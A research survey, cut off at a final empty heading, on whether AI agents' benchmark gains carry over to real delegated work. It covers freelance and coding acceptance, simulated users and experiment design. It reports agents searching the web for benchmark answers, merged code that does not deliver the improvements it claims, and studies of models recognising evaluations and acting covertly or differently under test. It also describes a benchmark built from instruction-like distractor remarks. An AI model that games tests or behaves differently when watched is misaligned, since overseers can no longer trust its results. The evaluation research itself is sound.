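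In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models can do worse than smaller ones. In their benchmark, DistractionIF, a model has to process a text, for example by translating it. The text contains three stray remarks that look like instructions, such as a request for a different format, and the model should treat them as part of the text. In the customer records, a similar remark would be an old note saying "delete this entry".

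Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did the task and ignored all three remarks 66.0% of the time, while the largest, with 235 billion, did so only 37.6% of the time. Adding reasoning made the standard Qwen3 models worse up to about 32 billion parameters, but it helped the three that use only part of their network for each token. Leading commercial models generally did better than the open ones, though none was fully resistant to the remarks.

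There was no version of these tasks without the remarks, so the results don't show how much each model lost. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models see instructions where smaller ones see only text. As evidence, they measured how surprising each model found a distracted answer compared with a correct one. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for one with 32 billion parameters. But the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model, so the larger models may simply have found its style more familiar. (Here too, training helped. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 60.0% to 75.5% in one setting.)

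*VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removes details that a person wouldn't need from instructions for simulated household robots. For example, "heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread". Three reviewers had to agree that the shorter instruction was still clear and meant the same thing. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 49.1% to 39.5% with the shorter instructions.

The study contains only four models, all fairly old, but two are successive generations of the same size. With short instructions instead of full ones, Qwen2-VL-72B's score fell from 35.4% to 29.9%, while the newer Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 43.5% to 28.4%. The newer model was 8 points better with the full instructions but slightly worse with the short ones. One pair doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that a gain can depend entirely on details that people leave out.

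### Why the studies disagree

Models nearly always lose some performance under stress. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made tools fail for seven models on ten sets of tasks. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The exception was a small increase on a set of only 50 tasks, which could easily be chance.

How the loss varies with size is less clear, even within one study. Three Qwen3 models had opposite patterns on a set of 473 customer-service tasks and a set of 200 tasks that require a series of correct tool calls:

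| Qwen3 model | Customer service, clean | With failures | Retention | Tool calls, clean | With failures | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 67.0% | 41.9% | 63% | 26.0% | 14.5% | 56% |
| 32 billion | 70.2% | 49.1% | 70% | 39.5% | 19.0% | 48% |
| 235 billion | 72.7% | 58.8% | 81% | 59.5% | 26.0% | 44% |

In customer service, the larger models are only slightly better when the tools work, but much better when the tools fail. On the tool-call tasks, the largest model succeeds more often than the smallest in both conditions, but its success rate falls almost three times as far under stress (33.5 points against 11.5) and its retention is lower. Whether size appears to help can therefore depend on whether we compare stressed scores or retention.

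The severity of the disturbance also matters. Chen and colleagues gave each tool call a 40% chance of going wrong, up to five faults per task, and sometimes blocked a tool completely. Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues' agents faced a lasting failure in about 2% of calls, which probably explains why most of their models seemed almost unaffected by tool failures.

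Much of the disagreement also comes from the choice of models. If Li and colleagues had stopped at GPT-5, they would have found no benefit from size or newer generations, because every model they had tried by then scored at the floor. The models Zhou and colleagues tested may be below a similar threshold. Most of the evidence that strength doesn't help comes from small or old models, and the clearest evidence that it does comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had 50 failures in the big shop, so even a strong model can lose everything when the task gets larger.

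The type of obstacle probably matters too. More reasoning can help an agent compare prices it has already seen, but not products on pages it never opens, and it cannot supply a phone number that only the manager knows. The gains in CAVEAT may therefore not carry over to incomplete instructions, where the agent has to notice what is missing and ask.

Scores from tests where the tools work would be a poor way to choose among these models. On the customer-service tasks, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters scored 71.9% when the tools worked, almost the same as the 72.7% for the model with 235 billion. When the tools failed, the small model scored 25.2% and the large one 58.8%.

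## Evidence from paid and deployed work

Tests that researchers design, even those with failing tools or missing facts, may not show whether people accept agents' work in practice, or whether they accept more of it as benchmark scores rise. Some researchers have asked experts to judge agents on jobs that professionals were previously paid to do. Others have tracked what happened to agents' code in real software projects.

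### Freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The agent gets the written brief and the input files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

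| Agent or model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

Manus, the best agent in the first results, completed 2.5% of the projects (six) but earned only 1.2% of the money ($1,720 of $143,991). Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. In one typical failure, the brief asked for an eight-minute video and the agent delivered eight seconds, which clearer instructions wouldn't have prevented.

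The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but 15.8% is more likely to be right because it equals 38 of 240 projects.) Not all of the increase from six projects to 38 is due to better models. The newer models also worked in stronger harnesses, with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

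Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is fairer, since both ran in Claude Code with these additions. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more per token.

An automatic grader would have overstated the progress. The Center for AI Safety built one from a language model and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of four earlier models' work as people did, around 3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the picture was supposed to show a 3D model, and a grader had to open that 3D model to notice that it was malformed.

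Human evaluators may miss things too, since they spent an average of 11 minutes judging projects that often took more than a day. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in the first round, but agreement was easy to reach because nearly every deliverable failed. Someone who rejected everything would have matched the final verdict at least 97% of the time.

### Expert comparisons in 44 occupations

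OpenAI's benchmark of office work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), produced much higher scores in the same year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared the models' deliverables with a professional's, without being told which was which, and rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's as good as the professional's or better. These launch scores are for models now more than a year old, so they don't show what current models can do.

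GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference is probably because the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include far more animation, audio and 3D design than GDPval's tasks. A manager should therefore look for results on work like her own before relying on either number.

Even a large rise in the win rate may save an expert little time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average without the model, and reviewing a deliverable took 109. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, and their figures imply that using it would raise the expert's time to about 464 minutes per task. With GPT-5, it would take about 360. The win rate tripled, but the time per task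 fell by only 22%, because the expert still has to review every deliverable and redo most of the tasks.

Those estimates leave out the cost of serious mistakes. When further experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. (In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.)

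If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, just under 2% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. An expert who caught none of these would lose all the time she saved if each one took up somewhere between 40 and 50 hours. The ratings cover only GPT-5, so they don't show whether newer models make fewer catastrophic mistakes.

In one GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. This is evidence that incomplete instructions lower the quality of professional work as well as benchmark scores. The experiment can't show whether models are improving at such tasks, because it tested only GPT-5. It also used an earlier version of the tasks, so its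 scores aren't comparable with the main results.

On GDPval, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, which fits METR's findings on software. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success did not fall as the time the professional had needed increased. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The half-life model would therefore be a poor guide to a mixed collection of freelance work.

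### The finished brief

Both benchmarks use realistic work products but unusually clear and complete instructions. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with the client, and when a brief was unclear or lacked materials, they asked the freelancer to fill the gaps. Patwardhan and colleagues describe their tasks as precisely specified and one-shot.

In both, the agent delivers once and evaluators judge the result. The second agent in the newer Remote Labor Index runs asks for revisions, but it checks the work against the same brief, whereas a client might change the brief after seeing a draft. Nobody builds on the deliverable afterwards, so damage like that in DELEGATE-52 cannot accumulate.

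The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is good evidence that the gains extend beyond artificial tasks. It doesn't show that agents have become better at handling missing facts or new requirements, because the designers removed both from the tasks.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Software offers a closer comparison between benchmark scores and acceptance. A programmer proposes a change to a shared project's code by opening a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and merges it into the project or rejects it.

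METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each submission. They accepted 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An adjusted rate of 100% therefore means that an agent did as well as those human solutions.

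The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, but maintainers would have merged their code for only about 21%. The adjustment raises that to roughly 32%, which is still 24 points below the benchmark score on average. Some of the rejected code didn't fix the problem or broke something else, and some worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

Benchmark scores in this sample rose from 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of solutions that maintainers would merge also rose, but unevenly. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet that share barely changed, because much of the new code passed the tests but was of poor quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality.

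Acceptance grew by an estimated 9.6 points a year less than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the benchmark when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Newer models had their code accepted more often, but it is uncertain whether the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance widened.

The gap might be smaller in practice. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a review. OpenAI has pointed out that pull requests in open-source projects often grew out of long discussions, so the problem description, the final code and the tests don't always match. An agent that receives only the description doesn't see what people agreed on in those discussions. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and the newest model in its study is from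 September 2025.

### What happens in real projects

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 pull requests that agents had opened in 489 popular Python projects by November 2025. They estimated each agent's chance of a merge, allowing for differences between projects:

| Agent | Chance of a merge | Account that opens the pull request |
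|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 84.3% | The user's own |
| OpenAI Codex | 73.5% | The user's own |
| Cursor | 63.9% | The user's own |
| GitHub Copilot | 59.6% | A bot's |
| Devin | 43.0% | A bot's |

The last column comes from *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same agents. When a pull request comes from the user's own account, that user usually merges it too. The three agents with the highest merge rates are the only ones whose users often merge their own requests, so the ranking may reflect who decides whether to merge as much as the quality of the code.

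Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. The chance of a merge was 65.4% in the first part and 67.7% in the last, and no difference between parts was statistically significant. Over the whole period, merge rates rose for Claude Code and Copilot and fell for Codex and Cursor. Acceptance in these projects therefore didn't clearly rise, even though coding benchmark scores were rising quickly at the time.

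The type of work mattered more. Maintainers merged most changes to documentation, software dependencies and automated build systems, often over 90% of them. Merge rates were lower or less stable for adding language models to a program, evaluating models and editing structured templates. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on rapidly changing tools and on specifications that other parts of the program rely on. This explanation fits the results on changing requirements, but they didn't measure whether any task's requirements had changed, and such tasks may be harder for other reasons.

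Merged code also doesn't always do what its author claims. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 changes that agents had made to speed up programs or reduce their use of memory and other resources. Maintainers merged 57% of those they had decided on. The researchers then ran 30 merged changes. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also altered how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover.

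Maintainers' decisions to merge seem to depend more on trust than on evidence. They merged between 31% and 37% of the changes when the agent had little or no history in the project, and 70% when it had a long record of merged work. Changes that came with tests were merged no more often than the rest. A good record may be a sensible reason to trust an agent, but merge rates can then rise because maintainers have become used to the agent, even if its code has not improved.

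### People who change their minds

Acceptance also depends on the person who delegates the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. The participants in the first two worked at a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots as it works.

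In the first study, participants asked the agent to order a pizza, collect recipes and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. At least seven of the 12 changed what they wanted after seeing some or all of the result. For example, five added food to their order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format. They couldn't have included these wishes in the original request because they didn't have them yet. A benchmark with fixed requirements leaves out such changes.

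Participants also differed in what they counted as correct. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six relevant recipes and decided that this was probably good enough. Aquarium ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, such as an average or the highest price. An automatic test with one right answer would have failed some work that a participant was happy with, and might have passed work that another would have rejected.

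But people also accepted mistakes that they would have wanted to fix. Of the 12 completed aquarium calculations, 10 were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it guessed. Only three participants noticed the guess, and none of them got the correct answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The third study used an improved version of the list. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

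Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked with small groups, and the wrong answers in the second study came from GPT-4o, an old model. A newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to see. If so, a higher acceptance rate would partly reflect errors that nobody caught.

### How people choose what to delegate

Records of real work cover only the tasks that people chose to give to agents. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, agents rarely worked on software licences or on the tokens that control access and spending, yet these changes had some of the highest merge rates. This could mean that agents are good at them, or that developers delegate only the simplest ones and do the rest themselves.

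People may also delegate harder work as models improve, which can hide the improvement completely. Suppose an older agent succeeds on 90% of easy jobs and 30% of hard ones, and a manager gives it 90 easy jobs and ten hard ones. It succeeds on 84 of the 100. A newer agent succeeds on 95% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, so the manager gives it 50 of each, and it succeeds on about 73. Its overall success rate is about 11 points lower even though it is better at both kinds of job. The flat merge rates in Python projects could therefore conceal real progress.

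They could also hide a lack of it, because the records don't show all the work that people do to fix a result. Qi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Watanabe and colleagues, in which maintainers merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half of those only after a person had revised them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a developer who wrote that Codex had done "a decent job" but that he had needed to fix a lot. He then closed the pull request because it was still incomplete. The records would have shown a success for the agent if he had finished the repairs, and nothing if he had given up before opening a pull request.

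Researchers can correct for some of this by comparing similar tasks and recording how long people spend on repairs. To fully correct for the developer's private judgment about which jobs an agent could handle, they would have to assign the jobs at random.

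## Experiments that would separate benchmark gains from reliable delegated work

Random assignment could show whether people accept more of a newer agent's work, but not why. If acceptance were no higher, the newer agent might be failing to ask for missing facts, or it might ask for them but mishandle changes in the requirements. Researchers can separate these explanations in a controlled experiment by choosing what each agent knows, when the requirements change and which mistakes it can undo.

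### One job in eight versions

Take the customer-records job and 149 others, drawn from work that people really delegate. Researchers write eight versions of each by combining three conditions:

| Condition | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They say that a father and son at one address are two customers | They leave this out, but the manager can answer questions |
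| Requirements | One entry per customer throughout | After 100 merges, the sales department wants one entry per branch |
| Errors | A deleted entry goes to a bin, and the agent can restore it | A deleted entry is gone |

An older and a newer model attempt every version, which makes 16 combinations per job. The clean condition is the version with complete instructions, fixed requirements and reversible errors. The design is crossed, meaning that every condition occurs with every combination of the others, so each run contributes to all three comparisons. Researchers can also test whether the conditions make each other worse, for example if an agent stops asking questions once the plan has changed.

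The versions should differ in nothing else. For each family of tasks, Ji and colleagues wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and produced the other 31 by mechanically swapping phrases. They also gave their scoring program two lists, one of the objects the agent should change and one of everything it must leave alone. The second list can serve as a preservation check in all eight versions.

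Irreversibility needs a different measure from the other two conditions, because a careful agent may succeed just as often when it can't undo a deletion. The main measures should be the number of severe errors and whether the agent checks or asks more often before deleting. The database should actually allow deletions to be undone in one version and not in the other, whereas UnderSpecBench changed only the wording of the request.

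### What each control rules out

Both models should use the same harness, tools and budget, so that a better harness can't explain the result. Such comparisons used to be rare. Kapoor and colleagues assembled nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their models with the same harness. Researchers should also hold the amount of reasoning constant, because more reasoning lowered accuracy in most of Kapoor and colleagues' runs. The shared harness may still suit one model better, so part of the experiment is worth repeating in a second harness.

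Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name. If researchers ran all the clean tasks in March and all the stressed ones in May, such a replacement could look like an effect of stress. They can prevent this by running all 16 combinations in random order over the same days.

The newer model may also have seen the tasks before. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents searching the Hugging Face website for a benchmark's answers instead of solving its tasks, and had to discard one harness because it contained leaked data. Memorised answers would probably raise scores more on the published version of a task than on an altered one, so a measured gain could combine real improvement with a false gain that disappears when the task is altered. New, unpublished tasks avoid this problem.

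For the incomplete instructions, researchers need to compare three conditions: the agent has all the information, it lacks some but can ask for it, or it lacks some and can't ask. Scale Labs used all three in HiL-Bench, and only the last would have to be added to the design here. Suppose the older model succeeds on 16% of incomplete tasks whether or not it can ask, while the newer one succeeds on 32% when it can ask. If the newer model also reaches 32% when it can't ask, it has become better at guessing or searching, and its questions don't raise its success rate. If it drops to 16%, the whole improvement comes from its questions.

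To test changing requirements, an experiment should continue the agent's work from the same point three times, once with the change and twice without it, because two continuations without the change can end differently by chance. In SWE-Shift, Huang and colleagues ran one continuation with the change and one without. At the point where one continuation introduces the new requirement, the other two should include a message that doesn't affect the task, such as a note that the office closes early on Friday. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the effect of the new requirement from the effect of the interruption.

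The newer model may recover from the change more easily because it had already produced a tidier table than the older model. To test this, part of the experiment should have both models take over the same half-finished table, prepared by a person. If the newer model's advantage disappears there, it came from the earlier work and not from better adaptation.

Whoever judges the results shouldn't know which model produced them. Programs can do most of the scoring, using tests that the researchers choose before they see any output. Human judges should receive the work in random order, without names or other clues to its origin. Researchers should also compare any automatic grader's scores with human judgments of both models' work, because a grader that is too generous to the newer model, as the Center for AI Safety's was, would show a gain even if the newer model were no better.

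### The gain under stress minus the clean gain

The experiment should produce one main number for each condition: the newer model's gain under stress minus its gain in the clean condition. Statisticians call this an interaction, because it measures how far the effect of one thing (the newer model) depends on another (the stress). With clean success rising from 40% to 80% and stressed success from 16% to 32%, as in the earlier example,

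$$D = (32 - 16) - (80 - 40) = -24 \text{ points}.$$

*D* is also the amount by which the gap shrank, so a *D* of −24 means that the gap grew by 24 points, even though the newer model still succeeds twice as often under stress.

The same four success rates look different on other scales, such as odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% corresponds to odds of 4.

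| Scale | Clean gain | Gain under stress | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | 16 | Smaller under stress |
| Success rate | × 2 | × 2 | The same |
| Odds | × 6 (0.67 to 4) | × 2.5 (0.19 to 0.47) | Smaller under stress |

The choice of scale can change which gain is larger. If clean success rises from 90% to 99% and stressed success from 20% to 35%, the stressed gain is larger in percentage points (15 against 9). It is much smaller in odds, because the clean odds grow elevenfold, from 9 to 99, while the stressed odds only about double.

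Researchers who choose a scale after seeing the results can therefore choose their conclusion. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials*, a guide for medical researchers, describes tests based on odds and tests based on added risks, and warns that unplanned analyses are prone to false positives. The plan should fix the scale, the main stressed version and the rule for what counts as a success.

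Percentage points are the best scale for a manager, who counts finished jobs. But clean success can't exceed 100%, so once a model is near that limit, almost any improvement under stress will make *D* positive. Researchers should therefore always report both gains as well as the difference between them.

### Why so many runs are necessary

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Suppose researchers divide *N* runs equally among four groups (older and newer model, clean and stressed), and σ is the standard deviation of a single result. To find the newer model's average gain, they compare one half of the runs with the other half. To find *D*, they combine four averages, each based on only a quarter of the runs:

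$$\text{SE(average gain)} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}, \qquad \text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The standard error of *D*, an interaction, is twice that of the average gain, a main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so detecting *D* takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average gain of the same size.

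Interactions are often smaller than main effects, so detecting them requires even larger samples. The figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) is for an interaction half as large as the main effect. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the required sample quadruples each time the interaction halves, from 664 participants for an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations to 2,656 for 0.3 and 10,624 for 0.15.

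With success rates like those in the example, researchers would need about 590 runs for an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 10 points, and about 2,360 runs for the same chance of detecting a *D* of 10 points. Running each of the 16 combinations once on each of 150 jobs would give 2,400 runs. With only 25 runs in each of the four groups, the standard error of *D* would be 17 points, so the example's *D* of −24 points could easily be due to chance.

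Small experiments can also mislead when they do find an effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* shows that a study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does detect the interaction, it overstates its size more than threefold on average. It is sensible to report the estimate with its margin of error, as *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* did because its trial was too small for a significance test.

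Pairing reduces the number of runs needed. Both models attempt the same jobs in every version, and researchers calculate *D* for each job and average the results. A job's difficulty then cancels out if it is the same in all four groups. If such differences in difficulty account for half of the variation between runs, about 1,180 runs are enough instead of 2,360. Jobs do differ a great deal in difficulty. Zhao cites a finding that all the runs of a task agreed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

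Pairing doesn't remove all the variation between jobs, because stress hurts some jobs more than others, and which jobs it hurts most may differ between models. Adding jobs can average out this variation, whereas repeating runs on the same 150 jobs can't. The margin of error should therefore be calculated by resampling whole jobs, not single runs.

Results from the 16 combinations can only suggest whether the newer model's extra loss from missing facts depends on a change of plan. This is a three-way interaction, and its standard error is twice as large again. Detecting it would take about 9,400 runs without pairing.

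The total doubles to 4,800 runs with the second undisturbed continuations and the runs in which the agent can't ask questions. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each, and the experiment would cost about $9,000 at that price. It would cost $720,000 at $150 a run, which was the budget for Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index.

### Severe errors that do not appear

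An agent that deletes nothing important in 300 runs may still delete something important in the next one. If the chance of a severe error is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, which medical researchers call the rule of three. So 300 runs without a severe error show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. An agent with a true rate of 0.4%, like the newer one in the invented cost comparison, would complete 300 runs without a severe error 30% of the time.

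*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If an audit catches only half of the severe errors, a 1% bound on detected errors allows a true rate of up to 2%. The number of runs that gave the agent a chance to do serious damage also matters, because the rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects of drugs. If only 60 of the 300 runs involved a record worth protecting, the bound for those jobs is 5%.

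The agreement between runs that makes pairing useful is a nuisance here, because a second run on the same job adds less information than a run on a new one. With *m* runs on each job and a correlation of *r* between them,

$$\text{equivalent independent runs} = \frac{\text{total runs}}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

With five runs of each of 100 jobs and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same job, the 500 runs count as about 167 independent ones (500/3). The bound is then 3/167, or 1.8%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent runs. Even unlimited runs of those 100 jobs would count as only 200 independent ones. These figures are approximate, and severe errors may be more or less correlated than ordinary failures. Researchers should also spread the runs over several batches so that shared faults don't raise the correlation further.

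This kind of test quickly becomes impossible as rates get lower. Rabanser and colleagues mention an industrial safety standard, SIL 4, that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. Showing that an agent meets it would take 300,000 independent runs without a dangerous failure. Distinguishing the invented agents' rates of 0.2% and 0.4% would take about 12,000 runs with each agent, and detecting an interaction between such rates would take even more.

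Researchers can learn more from each run by giving the agent a chance to cause severe damage in every test job, for example by including a duplicate entry with unpaid invoices attached. If the agent destroys the invoices in 5% of these runs, and a similar trap appears in one of every 50 ordinary jobs, the expected rate of such damage in ordinary work is 0.1%. This calculation requires a good estimate of how common the traps are, which has to come from records of real work.

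### Simulated users and real people

These experiments need thousands of runs, each with its own conversation, so simulated users will have to answer most of the agents' questions. Simulated users tend to be too helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

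The people wrote more briefly and less politely. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might say only that she needed help with a return. When that happens, the test doesn't measure whether the agent knows when to ask for the order number. More capable models weren't generally better at playing customers, and telling a model to behave more like the people in the study made it less realistic overall.

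The choice of simulated user also affects measured success. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That 8.9-point difference is almost as large as the 10-point interaction that the proposed experiment should detect. The researchers then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent's success rate was 30.8% on tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, and 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with one.

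Chance explains part of the first result. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task fails five times in a row 59% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were merely difficult. But it doesn't explain why the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Some results are more favourable to simulation. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people tried to pick out the real user from pairs of coding sessions. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which isn't reliably different from guessing. But a simulated user can sound like a person and still give the agent more information than a person would.

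A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic either. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that agents perform substantially worse when users are simulated by models trained on real conversations, because these models expose weaknesses that cooperative users hide. Zhou and colleagues also found that four specialised models lowered agents' success, to below the rate with people, but they attributed this to the models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions.

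If simulated users raise both models' stressed success by 14 points, *D* doesn't change, although both stressed scores are too high. *D* is wrong when simulated users help one model more than the other. For instance, a newer model might ask one long question about everything. A simulated manager would answer every part, while a real one might answer only the first.

Researchers can test the simulated users before relying on them. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds them from recorded coding sessions and replays each session with two agents. One repeats the actions the real user objected to, and the other avoids them. A faithful simulated user should make fewer corrections to the second agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures how much groups of real users differ from one another, which gives a standard for how much a simulated group may differ from real ones.

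Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold. Using 30 jobs and four groups, with three people per job in each group, would require 360 sessions. Without pairing, these sessions would reliably detect a *D* of about 26 points but not one of 10, so they could reveal a badly misleading simulation but could not replace the main experiment.

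### Stakes that a model may recognise as pretend

Another problem with testing irreversible errors is that the agent may detect that no real company will lose its invoices. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of such detection inside six models with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from ordinary ones, which means that, given one of each, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

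A model can hold this information without using it, and the evidence on whether it affects behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their actions. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

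Most of this research concerns deception and harmful requests, not careless deletions, so it is uncertain which way recognising a test would bias the results. A newer model that recognises tests more often might act more carefully in them, which would make its rate of severe errors look too low. It might instead delete things more freely because nothing is at stake, which would make the rate look too high.

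The best protection against agents behaving differently in tests is to make the stakes as real as possible while keeping the damage repairable. Agents could work on a company's actual records and be unable to undo deletions, while researchers keep a backup the agents can't reach. Researchers could also give half the jobs obvious signs of a test, such as customers called Test User 1, and compare error rates. If a model behaves the same with and without these signs, its results are easier to trust, though it may have recognised the test in both cases.

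### Tasks selected because models fail them

Benchmark designers often keep the tasks that current models fail, because these leave room for improvement. This can make a newer model look better even when it isn't. For example, if an older model succeeds on 80% of one kind of task and 20% of another, and a newer model does the reverse, both succeed on half of an equal mix. If researchers keep only the tasks from that mix that the older model failed in one trial, 80% of those will be of the second kind. In fresh runs on the selected tasks, the older model succeeds on 32% and the newer one on 68%.

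Selecting on failures under stress is particularly harmful here because it can lower the older model's stressed score more than its clean score, which adds to the newer model's gain under stress and pushes *D* upward. Screening with a different model doesn't fully solve the problem, since that model may share weaknesses with one of the two. Zhao makes a similar point about METR's data, where dropping the tasks that all or none of the other models solve generally biases the estimates.

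Choosing tasks that models fail suits a benchmark such as HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents ask for help. For this experiment, researchers should sample jobs from real requests before running any model, have people check that each job is possible, and keep all those that are. Some will be too easy or too hard to separate the models, but removing them after seeing the scores would again make the selection depend on the models' results.

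### Randomly assigned work

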